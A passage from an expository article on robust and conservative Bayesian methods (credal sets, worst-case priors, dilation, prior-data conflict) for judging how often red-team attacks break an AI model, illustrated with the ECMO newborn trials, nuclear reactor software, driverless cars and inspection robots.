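| List of A, B and C | 0.01 to above 0.9999 | 0.15 to above 0.9999 | 0.03 to 0.9997 | 0.1% to 2.9% |
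| Box, t from 1% to 10%, s from 2 to 20 | 0.02 to 0.93 | 0.15 to 0.99 | 0.03 to 0.41 | 0.04% to 2.9% |
| A's prior with ε = 0.1 | 0.90 to above 0.9999 | 0.93 to above 0.9999 | 0.52 to 0.9998 | 0.09% to 0.17% |
| Near-ignorance, s = 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.39 to 1 | 0.09 to 0.39 | 0 to 2.0% |
| Near-ignorance, s = 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.09 to 1 | 0.01 to 0.40 | 0 to 3.8% |

After one failure, the contamination range and the box range don't overlap, although both analysts allowed for uncertainty about the prior.

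### Nineteen newborns

Doctors faced a version of this problem in the 1980s with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates a patient's blood outside the body. Newborns with severe persistent pulmonary hypertension seemed to do far better on it than on conventional ventilation, but the evidence came mostly from studies without a control group. The one randomised trial, in Michigan, used a method that assigned more babies to whichever treatment was doing better. All 11 babies on ECMO survived, and the only baby on conventional treatment died.

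*Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) reports a second trial, at two Harvard hospitals, which stopped randomising after the fourth death in either group. By then, all 9 babies on ECMO had survived, compared with 6 of 10 on conventional treatment. The next 20 babies all received ECMO, and 19 survived. Given the results for the first 19 babies, how probable was it that ECMO had the higher survival rate?

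Walley used these data as his second example in 1996. Walley, Gurrin and Burton also analysed them that year in *Analysis of Clinical Data Using Imprecise Prior Probabilities* and, according to Bernard, proposed a separate near-ignorance model with s = 1 for each treatment. The least favourable posterior for ECMO adds one imaginary death to the ECMO group and one imaginary survivor to the other. For the first 19 babies, the probability that ECMO is better then ranges from 0.946 to 1. The lower figure is one minus 0.054, the P value that Ware obtained from Fisher's exact test, the standard test for small tables of this kind. They match because, as Bernard shows, the two s = 1 models reproduce that test. Lee's *Imprecise Dirichlet Model* reworks Walley's own 1996 version, which uses s = 2 for each treatment and gives a range of 0.815 to 1.

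Other statisticians tried particular priors on the same 19 babies.

| Priors | Probability that ECMO has the higher survival rate |
|---|---|
| Ware, ignoring earlier patients | 0.89 |
| Ware, using earlier patients | 0.996 |
| Kass and Greenhouse, selected priors centred on no difference | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| Kass and Greenhouse, least favourable sceptical prior | 0.67 |
| Near-ignorance, s = 1 for each treatment | 0.946 to 1 |
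| Near-ignorance, s = 2 for each treatment | 0.815 to 1 |

Ware's priors gave a one-third probability to the two survival rates being exactly equal, and Ware emphasized that the probability of ECMO being worse was only 0.01. Kass and Greenhouse replied that the relevant figure was 0.11, the probability that ECMO was no better, since doctors would presumably keep the conventional treatment if the two were equal. Armitage and Coad distrusted any analysis that made the evidence from the first phase look much stronger than Fisher's test did, and they attributed Ware's small probabilities partly to an arbitrary choice in the prior.

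The 0.67 comes from a prior that gave ECMO a 75% chance of being the worse treatment. That figure lies outside both near-ignorance ranges, just as C's answer lay outside the range for s = 1. Kass and Greenhouse considered this prior too conservative, and concluded from the 84 priors they tried that the evidence was probably enough to stop randomising. An analysis using only the near-ignorance model would not have shown that a determined sceptic could remain unconvinced.

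### Evidence for the limits

The ECMO trial also shows how earlier evidence can mislead. To plan it, Ware and colleagues looked through the two hospitals' records and found 13 babies with severe disease in 1982 and 1983, of whom only 2 had survived. In the trial, 6 of 10 survived on conventional treatment. Ware acknowledges a selection effect, because the team had searched the records for a group with high mortality. A developer looking for a comparable earlier model can make the same mistake in the opposite direction, by choosing the predecessor, or the type of attack, with the fewest recorded failures.

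Kass and Greenhouse gave the 13 earlier babies less weight because, if earlier and new patients had been interchangeable, the trial would not have needed a control group. If an old model's failure rate carried over to its successor, there would likewise be no need to test the successor. One of their methods was to mix the prior based on the earlier patients equally with a uniform prior. For the red team, this means mixing A's prior equally with B's. After 50 clean trials, the mixture gives a probability of 0.99 that the model is acceptable, so the old record still has a large influence. After one failure, it gives 0.73, compared with 0.9997 under A's prior alone, because the old record loses influence when the new results conflict with it.

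The amount of relevant evidence can also limit s. A prior worth 1,000 trials needs evidence from about 1,000 trials of a similar model under similar attacks. If the predecessor had only 200 trials, s = 1,000 is hard to defend, and any change in the safeguards or the attack method is a reason to lower s further.

Where there are few records, the analyst can ask experts. The organisers of a European trial did this when comparing treatments for children with polyarteritis nodosa, a rare inflammatory disease. Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues calculate in *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of trials in rare diseases* that a definitive comparison would take 513 patients in each group, but 20 to 30 hospitals could recruit only about 40 patients in four years. The organisers therefore held a meeting, described in *Elicitation of expert prior opinion*, and asked specialists for the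 probability that a patient on the standard drug would be in remission within six months, and how the new drug would compare. They then combined the answers with unpublished data from a trial in a related disease.

Red-team specialists could answer a similar question, such as how many of 100 attempts of a stated kind they expect to succeed, and how far off they might be. For a credal set, it is better to keep each expert's answer as a separate prior, because an average would hide the disagreement that the range is supposed to show.

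Results of related tests can sometimes support only one of the two limits. Suppose an automated attack tool, clearly weaker than the human team, broke the model in 2 of 1,000 attempts. The rate at which the human team breaks the model is then unlikely to be much below 0.2%, which is a reason to exclude priors concentrated on lower rates, but the test gives little information about how high the rate could be. In medicine, *Advantages of Bayesian monitoring methods* similarly uses data from previous trials to build both a neutral and an enthusiastic prior for a study of cooling in newborns.

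### Fixing the set before the trials

None of these sources determines the limits exactly, so an analyst can adjust them after seeing the results. Suppose the developer of the model in the running example hopes to report a lower probability of at least 0.95, but gets 0.93 with A's prior and ε = 0.1. Reducing ε to 0.07 is enough to reach 0.95, and no reader could say why 7% doubt is less reasonable than 10%. A critic who wants a smaller value can raise the box's upper limit on s from 20 to 200. This admits a much more confident version of C and reduces the lower probability from 0.15 to practically zero.

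Dropping priors because they predicted the results badly introduces a bias, although it seems more principled. Berger and Berliner study a formal version of this, which picks from the contamination set the single prior that made the observed data most probable. After a clean result, that prior always puts the whole contamination on a failure rate of exactly zero, because a zero rate makes a clean result certain. For any set of this kind, the selected prior then gives the most favourable answer in the range. With B's uniform prior as the base and ε = 0.1, it gives a probability of 0.91 that the model is acceptable, whereas B alone gave 0.40.

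After a clinical trial of ECMO in adults, another group reanalysed the data with a range of priors and concluded that early ECMO could reduce deaths. The health technology assessment *Efficacy and Safety of Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation in Patients under Mechanical Ventilation* objected that nobody had planned the reanalysis in advance and that most of its priors were highly flexible. Although the reanalysis used several priors, the assessment warned of "p-hacking", the practice of running analyses until one gives the desired result.

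If the team publishes its set of priors before seeing the results, there is much less to suspect. It can still choose a favourable set, but it doesn't know which choice will turn out to be favourable, and outsiders can object before they have seen the results either. This protection is weaker if some results are already out. *Detailed statistical analysis plan for a secondary Bayesian analysis* set out its priors before the Bayesian analysis of a trial in 1,601 extremely preterm infants, but after the trial's main results had appeared. That rules out trying one prior after another on the data, but the authors could already tell which way a given prior would push the answer.

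A red team can go further because it has so few possible results. Before the first trial, it can publish the range that its set of priors will give for zero, one and two failures. With A, B and C, even a clean result leaves C at 0.15, so everyone can see in advance that 50 trials will not be enough under C. The developer can then pay for more trials or gather better evidence about the prior before anyone has a result to defend. If someone proposes another prior afterwards, the team can report the result under that prior on a separate line, with the date it was added.

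## Worst-case conclusions from partly stated beliefs

Each of the four constructions requires the analyst to specify whole distributions, or constants such as ε and s. An engineer who has reviewed a system can often say only something like "I am 80% sure that it fails less than once in a thousand uses". *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only a statement of this kind. The credal set contains every prior that agrees with the statement, and the analyst reports the least favourable posterior probability that any of them gives.

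In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues trace the problem to the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The software of its main protection system was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because there was a simpler hardware backup, and the regulators accepted that figure. At one stage, people seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of one in 10,000, then one in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as true. Nobody had said how confident "fairly confident" was, or how to account for the remaining doubt. Bishop and colleagues worked out when such reasoning is valid.

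### One stated belief

Suppose an assessor of the red team's model gives a probability of 0.8 to a failure rate θ of at most 0.1% and states no other beliefs. The remaining 0.2 could then lie anywhere above 0.1%. The claim is still that θ is at most 1%.

To find the worst prior, take the two parts separately. The 0.8 counts in the model's favour wherever it lies between 0 and 0.1%, so the worst place for it is where a clean result supports it least. Since (1 − θ)⁵⁰ falls as θ rises, that place is exactly 0.1%, where a clean result has a probability of 0.951. The 0.2 does the most damage just above 1%, like the worst contamination of A's prior, and a clean result has a probability of 0.605 there. The lower posterior probability that θ is at most 1% is therefore

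0.8 × 0.999⁵⁰ / (0.8 × 0.999⁵⁰ + 0.2 × 0.99⁵⁰) = 0.761 / (0.761 + 0.121) = 0.86.

The upper probability is 1, because the remaining 0.2 of probability could all lie on failure rates between 0.1% and 1%. Before testing, the range was 0.8 to 1, so 50 clean trials raised the lower end by only 0.06. After 500 clean trials, the lower end is 0.997. The calculation is just as easy for other strengths of belief.

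| Stated probability that θ is at most 0.1% | Lower probability that θ is at most 1%, after 50 clean trials | After 500 clean trials | Clean trials needed to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 569 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 326 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.997 | 173 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.999 | 83 |

The confidence bound requires 299 clean trials to reach the threshold, regardless of prior belief. With a stated belief of 0.8, the conservative method requires 126 fewer, but with a belief weaker than about 0.56, it requires more than 299.

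The stated belief also has to concern a lower failure rate than the claim does, or clean trials can't raise the lower probability. If the assessor had given a probability of 0.8 to a rate of at most 1%, the worst prior would put 0.8 at 1% and 0.2 immediately above it. A clean result is equally probable at both rates, so the lower probability would stay at 0.8 however many trials the team ran. If the developer tightened the threshold to 0.05%, a belief about 0.1% would give the claim no support, because the whole 0.8 could lie above the new threshold.

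### After a failure

If one of the 50 trials fails, the likelihood becomes proportional to θ(1 − θ)⁴⁹, which is zero when θ is zero. The worst case now places the 0.8 at a failure rate of exactly zero. A model that never fails could not have produced the failure, so Bayes' rule removes the 0.8 completely and leaves only failure rates above 1%. The lower probability that the model is acceptable drops from 0.86 to 0 and would stay there even if a million clean trials followed.

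Few assessors who started at 0.8 would react like this. But the assessor has said nothing to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from a rate of zero, and has left out the belief that the model is not perfect. Suppose the assessor adds a floor by saying that θ is certainly at least 0.01%. In the worst case, all of the 0.8 is then at 0.01% and all of the 0.2 is at 2%, the observed rate. The lower probability is 0.05, or 0.21 if the floor is 0.05%. Further testing can also make up for the failure. With the floor at 0.01%, the lower probability reaches 0.95 after 621 trials, including the failed one, compared with 173 if none fails.

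Hardly anyone would object to a floor above zero for language models, because AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried. A specific value for the floor is harder to defend, though results from a weaker automated attack tool could help set it.

The assessor can state a probability for a band of low but non-zero rates instead of a floor held with certainty. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) show that once any failure has occurred, the assessor must state probabilities for at least three intervals to avoid a worst case of zero under their version of the method. They call the complaint that zero is too harsh misguided, because the method can only be as cautious as the assessor's limited beliefs and observations allow. They also discuss a developer who fixes the fault and restarts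 the count. Littlewood and Wright had shown that it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix made no difference.

### A different worst case for each question

Bishop and colleagues studied the probability that the next demand fails, which an engineer could enter into the safety case for a whole plant. In one example, an expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.0005. Before any testing, the expert's remaining 1% of probability could all lie on a failure rate of 100%, so the worst-case probability of failure is 0.0105, or 21 times the expert's figure. It falls to 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure, and to 0.000504 after 1,000.

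For the red team's assessor, whose belief is 0.8, the same calculation gives a worst-case probability of 0.27% that the next trial fails. The prior that produces this result puts the remaining 0.2 at a failure rate of 2.2%, rather than slightly above 1%. A much higher rate would make the next failure more likely, but the 50 clean trials almost rule it out. A rate of 1% fits the clean record better but adds less to the probability of failure.

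Each prior gives the worst case for only one of the two quantities. With the 0.2 at 2.2%, the probability that the model is acceptable would be 0.92 instead of the worst-case 0.86. With the 0.2 just above 1%, the probability that the next trial fails would be 0.22% instead of 0.27%. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn against using the worst prior for one quantity to calculate another. Any error this causes is optimistic, so evaluators who report several quantities have to find the worst prior for each one separately.

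### Why a few points are enough

Salako and Muhammad treat all such calculations as one optimisation problem. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into intervals and states a probability pᵢ for each. Let g(θ) be the likelihood of the observed results at failure rate θ, and let f(θ) be g(θ) multiplied by the probability of some future event, such as no failures in the next m demands. The posterior probability of the event is the prior average of f divided by the prior average of g. The problem is to minimise this ratio over all priors that have the stated probabilities.

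There are infinitely many such priors, but the search needs only those that put each interval's probability at a single point. To see why, suppose a prior in the set has ratio R, so that f − Rg averages zero under it. Let S be the sum of pᵢ[f(xᵢ) − Rg(xᵢ)] over the intervals, where xᵢ is a point in interval i. If each xᵢ is drawn from the prior within its interval, S averages zero, so it can't be positive for every choice of points or negative for every choice. Since f and g are continuous, S must be zero for some choice, and putting each pᵢ at its chosen point gives a prior with the same ratio R.

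The analyst therefore only has to search over one number per interval. When the record contains no failures, the solution places each probability as close as its interval allows to one critical failure rate, which depends on the data and the question. In the calculation for the next trial, that rate was 2.2%. The probability of 0.2 could be placed exactly at that rate, while the closest allowed point for the probability of 0.8 was 0.1%.

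To see how much difference the method makes, Salako and Muhammad returned to Littlewood and Wright's reactor example, in which a uniform prior required 4,602 clean demands. From that prior they kept only the probabilities that the failure rate was below one in a million, between one in a million and a second limit, or above that limit. They tried second limits of one in 10,000, one in 50,000 and one in 100,000.

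| Claim about future demands | Clean demands needed with the full uniform prior | With three stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No failure in the next 46, with probability 0.990 | 4,602 | 39,294 to 46,861 |
| No failure in the next 500, with probability 0.902 | 4,602 | 41,140 to 49,322 |
| No failure in the next 1,000, with probability 0.822 | 4,602 | 43,119 to 51,882 |

If one demand fails, the total for the first claim rises to 9,229 with the uniform prior and to between 52,320 and 62,567 with the three probabilities.

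The size of the gap depends on how much of the prior the assessor states. It is roughly tenfold here because the three statements keep so little of the uniform prior. With the second limit at one in 10,000, for instance, the assessor says almost nothing except that the failure rate is probably higher than that. Salako and Muhammad point out that as the intervals get narrower, the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

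Assessor B's uniform prior shows this convergence in the running example. After 50 clean trials, the full prior gives a probability of 0.40 that the model is acceptable. If B states only the 1% probability that θ is at most 1%, the lower probability is 0.01. If B states a probability for every band of θ one percentage point wide, the lower probability rises to 0.29, and with bands a tenth of that width it rises to 0.39. So nearly all of B's 0.40 comes from the smooth shape of the prior, which B may have chosen only for convenience.

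### Conservatism and robustness

Salako and Muhammad distinguish conservatism from robustness, although both use sets of priors. A robust analysis tests whether the posterior range is narrow, while a conservative analysis tests only whether the worst value in that range is good enough. Conservative analysis is therefore a special case of the worst-case rules in decision theory.

A narrow range does not by itself justify release. If the probability that the model is acceptable ranges from 0.10 to 0.12, the result is robust, but no cautious developer would release the model. A range of 0.96 to 1 is wider, but every value in it meets a requirement of 0.95.

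Reporting only the worst value can mislead when that value is low. After one failure in 50 trials, the assessor with the single belief of 0.8 has a lower probability of 0, which looks like a conclusion against the model. The upper probability is still 1, because 0.8 of the probability could lie at a failure rate of 0.1% and the other 0.2 just above it. The full range of 0 to 1 shows that the stated belief and the trials together do not narrow the probability at all.

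### A prior that nobody holds

The assessor's beliefs are the stated probabilities, and the worst-case prior is a cautious reading consistent with them. Because this prior allows only two failure rates, an obvious objection is that no assessor believes it. Salako and Muhammad reply that these priors don't represent the assessor's beliefs as such.

This logic is sound. The 0.86 holds for every prior that assigns probability of at least 0.8 to failure rates of at most 0.1%, including the smooth and sensible ones. A reader who accepts the 0.8 can use the 0.86 without thinking about point masses.

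The objection is stronger when an assessor believes more than they have stated. In Bishop and colleagues' method, the expert's worst-case probability of failure can never fall below the original 0.0005, however long the clean record, and they themselves think most real experts would find this "too conservative". In the running example, the assessor might be willing to add that, above 0.1%, higher failure rates are never more likely than lower ones. This extra belief rules out the spike just above 1% and raises the lower probability from 0.86 to 0.94. Because the belief is stated, readers can reject it if they think the model may have a specific weakness that makes a rate of 1% or 2% especially likely.

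Bishop and colleagues suggest two ways to strengthen the statement. The expert can give a probability for a second, much lower limit, although people are bad at judging such extremes, or a probability that the system has no faults at all. In their example, the worst case after 50 clean demands falls from 0.00057 to 0.00012 if the expert is 90% sure that the software is perfect. They consider such confidence easier to justify for a very simple design with some formal proof of correctness. A large language model has neither, so its assessors will have to rely on the second limit or on beliefs about the prior's shape.

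### Driverless cars and underwater robots

Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and the developer in the example aims for a car a hundred times safer. The assessor states a probability of 0.9 that the car has reached this goal, and adds that its rate can't be below one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail even if the software is perfect. The assessor might base the 0.9 on simulations and on a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional means.

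A RAND Corporation study that used confidence bounds found that the car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The conservative method requires 69 million miles with the stated belief of 0.9, and 476 million with a stated belief of 0.1.

A single death changes the comparison, and for a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance is then 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior and 3.88 billion with the conservative method, even with the belief of 0.9. The floor of one in 10¹⁵ prevents a result of zero but gives little other protection, because it is so far below the claimed rate that one death is overwhelming evidence against the car's rate being at the floor.

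Zhao, Salako and colleagues also consider what happens when the developer updates the car. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% sure that version B is no worse. B then needs about 19 million miles to support the same claim. If the assessor is only 80% sure, B needs about 170 million, more than A needed from scratch. In the worst case, A is close to perfect and B is just over the limit, so A's clean record doesn't reduce the 20% doubt about B. The same problem can arise when an assessor carries a clean red-team record over to a new version of a model because it is "probably no worse". If there is evidence for a direct statement about the new version, the assessor may do better to use that.

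*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) also uses the one-sided method, applying it to a simulated underwater robot that turns valves and can fail catastrophically in muddy water. The analysis started with a probability of 0.9 that such a failure was impossible. After 49 simulated missions, the worst-case estimate was 3.2 failures per 100,000 steps in muddy water. The true rate in the simulation was 1 per 100,000, so the estimate was on the safe side even though the favoured belief was false.

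An upper limit on the rate is enough for catastrophes, but some rare events are desirable, so Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) compute both upper and lower limits in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*. Their robot inspects and cleans the chains that hold floating wind turbines in place, and its operators need to know how low the rate of successful cleaning could be and how high the rate of serious damage could be. For damage, they assign a probability of about 0.88 to rates below roughly 10⁻⁸ and 0.10 to rates between roughly 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, which leaves about 0.02 for anything higher.

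The robot uses these intervals in a model of its mission to calculate ranges for its energy use and its probability of mission failure, which must not exceed 5%. In one simulated mission, it failed twice to clean the third chain before succeeding on the third attempt. It had eight acceptable plans before the first attempt, seven before the second and five before the third. After 50 trials without a failure, the same two-sided treatment gives the red team's assessor a range of 0 to 0.27% for the probability that the next trial fails.

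### Evidence for the stated belief

A strong stated belief reduces the amount of testing needed, so it needs good evidence behind it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, show how much evidence is needed when failures must be extremely rare. Civil aircraft, for example, must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. An observer who starts from one standard form of complete ignorance and sees a system run for some period without failing should give even odds that it will run that long again without failing. To give even odds of a billion failure-free hours, that observer would first have to watch a billion of them, which would take over 100,000 years. If the goal is a million hours and the test lasts only a thousand, the observer must practically believe in the million hours beforehand.

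Littlewood and Strigini then ask whether a developer's track record could supply such a belief. If all n earlier products met the requirement, and the observer started out ignorant of the developer's success rate, the probability that the next one meets it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three successes out of three give 4/5, the 0.8 in the running example. They think even this is probably optimistic, because it treats the new product as another draw from the same population, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Building the record also takes about 3,000 trials without a failure for each earlier model if the requirement is a failure rate below 0.1%.

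Thorough analysis before release can also mislead. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where costly safety assessments were badly wrong. In a talk, Strigini (2023) recommended studying how often such claims have failed and using that frequency as the probability that a new claim is wrong. If one claim in ten has failed, a long safe record gradually shows that even a system whose claim was wrong can't be very dangerous. A developer whose earlier claims of a 0.1% failure rate had held nine times out of ten could state 0.9 for a new one, and would need 83 clean trials to reach a lower probability of 0.95. A developer whose claims had held half the time would need 326.

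## Why the range can stay wide, and what narrows it

A range can run from nearly 0 to nearly 1 because the evidence is too weak to settle the matter, or because the credal set includes priors that no informed person would hold. An analyst can find out which by identifying the prior behind each end of the range and asking whether anyone could defend it. In the running example, the lower value of 0.15 comes from C, who has defensible reasons for expecting the model to fail, so the range reflects a real disagreement.

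### A set that contains every prior

Someone who wants to assume nothing might allow every possible prior on θ. One such prior puts a billionth of its probability on a failure rate of 0.5% and the rest on 2%. A run of 500 clean trials is about 2,000 times as probable at 0.5% as at 2%, so it multiplies the odds on the lower rate by 2,000, to only 2 in a million. More clean trials would eventually outweigh this prior, but the set also contains one that starts from a billionth of a billionth, and others that start lower still. Other priors favour 0.5% just as strongly, so the posterior probability of the lower rate still ranges from 0 to 1 however long the testing goes on.

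*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) lists this problem, *belief inertia*, as one of two famous difficulties with updating credal sets. Bickis writes in *The Geometry of Imprecise Inference* that a usable set has to be almost uninformative before the data are seen and still allow learning from them.

### A judge that sometimes misses failures

Walley's near-ignorance model is such a set, but data narrow its range only if the scoring is free of errors. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, distinguish the true outcome of each trial from the recorded one. In red teaming, the recorded outcome is a human or automated judge's verdict on the transcript. If the judge can both miss real failures and flag false ones, however rarely, the probability that the next trial truly fails still ranges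 from 0 to 1 after any number of trials.

Their theorem gives exact conditions for each end of this range. The upper probability of a failure drops below 1 only if the record contains a verdict that a true failure could never have produced, and the lower probability rises above 0 only if it contains a verdict that only a true failure could have produced. A clean verdict meets the first condition only if the judge never passes a real failure as clean. False alarms do no harm here. But if the judge misses even one failure in a million, after 50 clean trials the upper probability that the next trial fails is 1 instead of 3.8% (with s = 2), and the lower probability that the model is acceptable is 0 instead of 0.09. Piatti and colleagues prove that learning also fails when the error rate changes from trial to trial, or when the analyst gives it a continuous probability distribution.

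The near-ignorance set includes priors whose mean t is arbitrarily close to 1, and these can keep the range wide. An assessor with such a prior is practically certain that every attack succeeds. A single clean trial would force the assessor to revise that belief if the judge were perfect, but if the judge misses 1% of failures, the assessor can attribute all 50 clean verdicts to the judge's mistakes. The probability of 50 such mistakes in a row, if every attack succeeded, is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so with s = 2, t has to be within about 10⁻⁹⁷ of 1 for this to be the more probable explanation.

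Capping t at 0.999 brings the upper probability that the next trial fails back down to 3.9%, almost the same as with a perfect judge. Piatti and colleagues point out that excluding extreme priors restores learning, but they object that the set then no longer expresses complete ignorance. This is true, but the capped set comes close, because the probability of a failure before testing still goes up to 0.999. The range of 0 to 1 comes from priors that nobody holds. This leaves open how much a judge's measured error rate should change the estimate.

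### Dilation

The other well-known difficulty is *dilation*. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines it as a case where the range for a claim after learning the answer to a question contains the earlier range, whatever the answer is.

*The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) illustrates the effect with two coin flips. Each flip is fair, but nobody knows whether or how one affects the other, so the probability q that both land heads can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Before the flips, the probability of heads on the second is exactly 1/2 for every q. If the first lands heads, that probability becomes 2q, and if it lands tails, 1 − 2q. Either result therefore widens the probability of heads on the second flip from exactly 1/2 to the full range from 0 to 1.

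This conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result, due to Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good, that free information is worth having before a decision. In a published comment on the paper, Constantinos Goutis replied that dilation adds no uncertainty, because the assessor never knew how the two flips were connected and the exact figure of 1/2 hid this.

Goutis's reply is convincing for the coins, and an auditor could be in the same position. Suppose half of a developer's past models had a certain weakness and half used a new training dataset, but the auditor has no idea whether the two facts are connected. Learning which dataset the latest model used would then widen the probability of the weakness from exactly 1/2 to anything between 0 and 1, whichever dataset it was. That range accurately reflects what the auditor knows, and the auditor can narrow it by checking the old models for a connection. Often,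 though, an assessor has some idea of the connection. One who thinks the coins are close to independent, with q between 0.2 and 0.3, gets a range of only 0.4 to 0.6.

Dilation can also affect claims about the failure rate itself. Take the assessor who gives a probability of exactly 0.8 to a failure rate of at most 0.1% and states nothing else. After one clean trial, the probability of that claim ranges from 0.8 to 1. The lower value occurs when the remaining 0.2 is placed just above 0.1%, where a clean trial is practically as probable as at 0.1%. The upper value occurs when it is placed at 100%, where a clean trial is impossible. After one failed trial, the range is 0 to 0.8. Either result moves the probability in the right direction but makes it less precise.

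*Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) examines when dilation occurs. Among sets built around a uniform distribution, whether dilation can occur depends on the set's shape, not its size. The only sets that never dilate are those that limit the ratio between a prior's highest and lowest density. If B's colleagues accept any prior whose density varies by at most a factor of 2, the probability that the model is acceptable ranges from 0.25 to 0.57 after 50 clean trials and from 0.987 to 0.997 after 500. The odds at the two ends always differ by a factor of 4, so no result can widen that gap.

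Wasserman and Seidenfeld also found that dilation fades when the assessor states probabilities for narrower intervals of the parameter. They advised robust Bayesians not to worry about dilation yet, but not to dismiss it either. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* adds that the opposite effect, *contraction*, should be just as unsettling, because the range narrows whatever the assessor learns.

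### Priors known only by a few summaries

Suppose the other assessors accept C's prior mean of 10% and standard deviation of 6.5%, but see no reason for the Beta shape. The credal set then contains every prior with that mean and standard deviation. One of them puts half its probability on a failure rate of about 3.5% and half on about 16.5%. It gives acceptable failure rates no probability, so the probability that the model is acceptable stays at 0 after any number of clean trials. Another puts probability 0.3 on a failure rate of zero and 0.7 on 14.3%. Fifty clean trials almost rule out the higher rate and raise the probability that the model is acceptable to 0.999. C's answer of 0.15 therefore depended heavily on the shape of the prior.

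Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, prove a much stronger result for measurements on a continuous scale. In their main example, an analyst wants the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The prior is a probability distribution over all the distributions that could have generated the data. The analyst specifies it only for the first k moments (the averages of the measured quantity, its square, its cube and so on). Even if k is very large, the posterior estimate of the mean can be anything from nearly 0 to nearly 1, however many measurements the analyst takes. The result requires the analyst's distribution for the moments to have a density and the instrument to record the measurements finely enough.

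They demonstrate the mechanism with a single measurement of 0.5. One family of smooth distributions gives an estimate of 0.5 for the mean. A second family is almost identical, except that its distributions have a tiny gap around 0.5 unless their mean is close to 1. A measurement of 0.5 is then nearly impossible unless the mean is close to 1, so the estimate is nearly 1. Only measurements inside the gap could distinguish the two families.

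One objection to this prior is that its gap is exactly where the measurement fell, and nobody would have expected a gap at precisely 0.5. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior in a robust analysis always depends on the data, so the objection would rule out the whole method. Their answer is too strong, because a prior that depends on the data can still be plausible. After one failure in 50 trials, the worst contamination of A's prior also depended on the data, but it was at a failure rate of 2%, which people could have taken seriously before testing.

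Their second answer is harder to dismiss. In another example, the quantity of interest has an upper value of 1/2 before any data are observed. If every distribution in the model gives the observed data the same probability, the upper value stays at 1/2, because the data provide no information about which distribution is right. If those probabilities can range from half to twice a reference value, the upper value rises to 0.8, and with a factor of 10 it reaches 0.99. The same differences in probability that make it possible to learn from the data also allow a badly chosen prior to distort the answer.

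Two statisticians suggested remedies in the discussion of Owhadi and Scovel's later summary in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. David Rohde proposed dividing the scale into a few bins. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that coarse bins make the answer robust, but said they also make it less able to converge on the truth. Christian Hennig, discussing a related result about small changes to a prior, said that Bayesians could avoid priors that look silly. Owhadi and Scovel accepted this when the parameter has a bounded range and the model contains the truth, but not when the model is wrong.

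A red team that scores each trial as failure or no failure already follows Rohde's advice, because it uses only two bins. With two outcomes, the prior is a distribution over the single number θ, and the theorem does not apply. A team that models the full distribution of a harm score recorded to several decimal places is closer to the dangerous case. Even with two outcomes, the earlier range of 0 to 0.999 shows that specifying a mean and a standard deviation is not enough to narrow the range. Specifying probabilities for bands of θ restricts the set of priors much better.

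### When the data contradict the prior

A range can also be too narrow. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (Walter and Coolen, 2016) describes an engineer who expects a machine component to last 9 weeks on average and gives this guess the weight of two observations. Two components then fail after 1 and 2 weeks. The standard calculation lowers the expected lifetime to 6.44 weeks and cuts the standard deviation of the underlying parameter from 146 to 61, so the engineer ends up more confident despite having been badly wrong. An engineer who expected 7 weeks and saw failures after 6 and 7 would reach almost the same posterior.

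The Beta family and other convenient priors hide a conflict between the prior guess and the data, because their total weight grows by the same amount whether or not the two agree. A credal set can have the same flaw. If s is fixed and t varies from t₁ to t₂, the probability that the next trial fails has a range of width s(t₂ − t₁)/(n + s). This width does not depend on the number of failures, so no result, however surprising, can widen the range.

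Walter and Coolen let both the guess and the strength of the prior vary. The table shows both versions for 50 red-team trials, with t between 1% and 10%.

| Failures in 50 trials | Probability that the next trial fails, s = 20 | The same, s from 2 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% to 2.9% | 0.04% to 2.9% |
| 3 | 4.6% to 7.1% | 4.6% to 7.1% |
| 25 | 36.0% to 38.6% | 36.0% to 48.5% |

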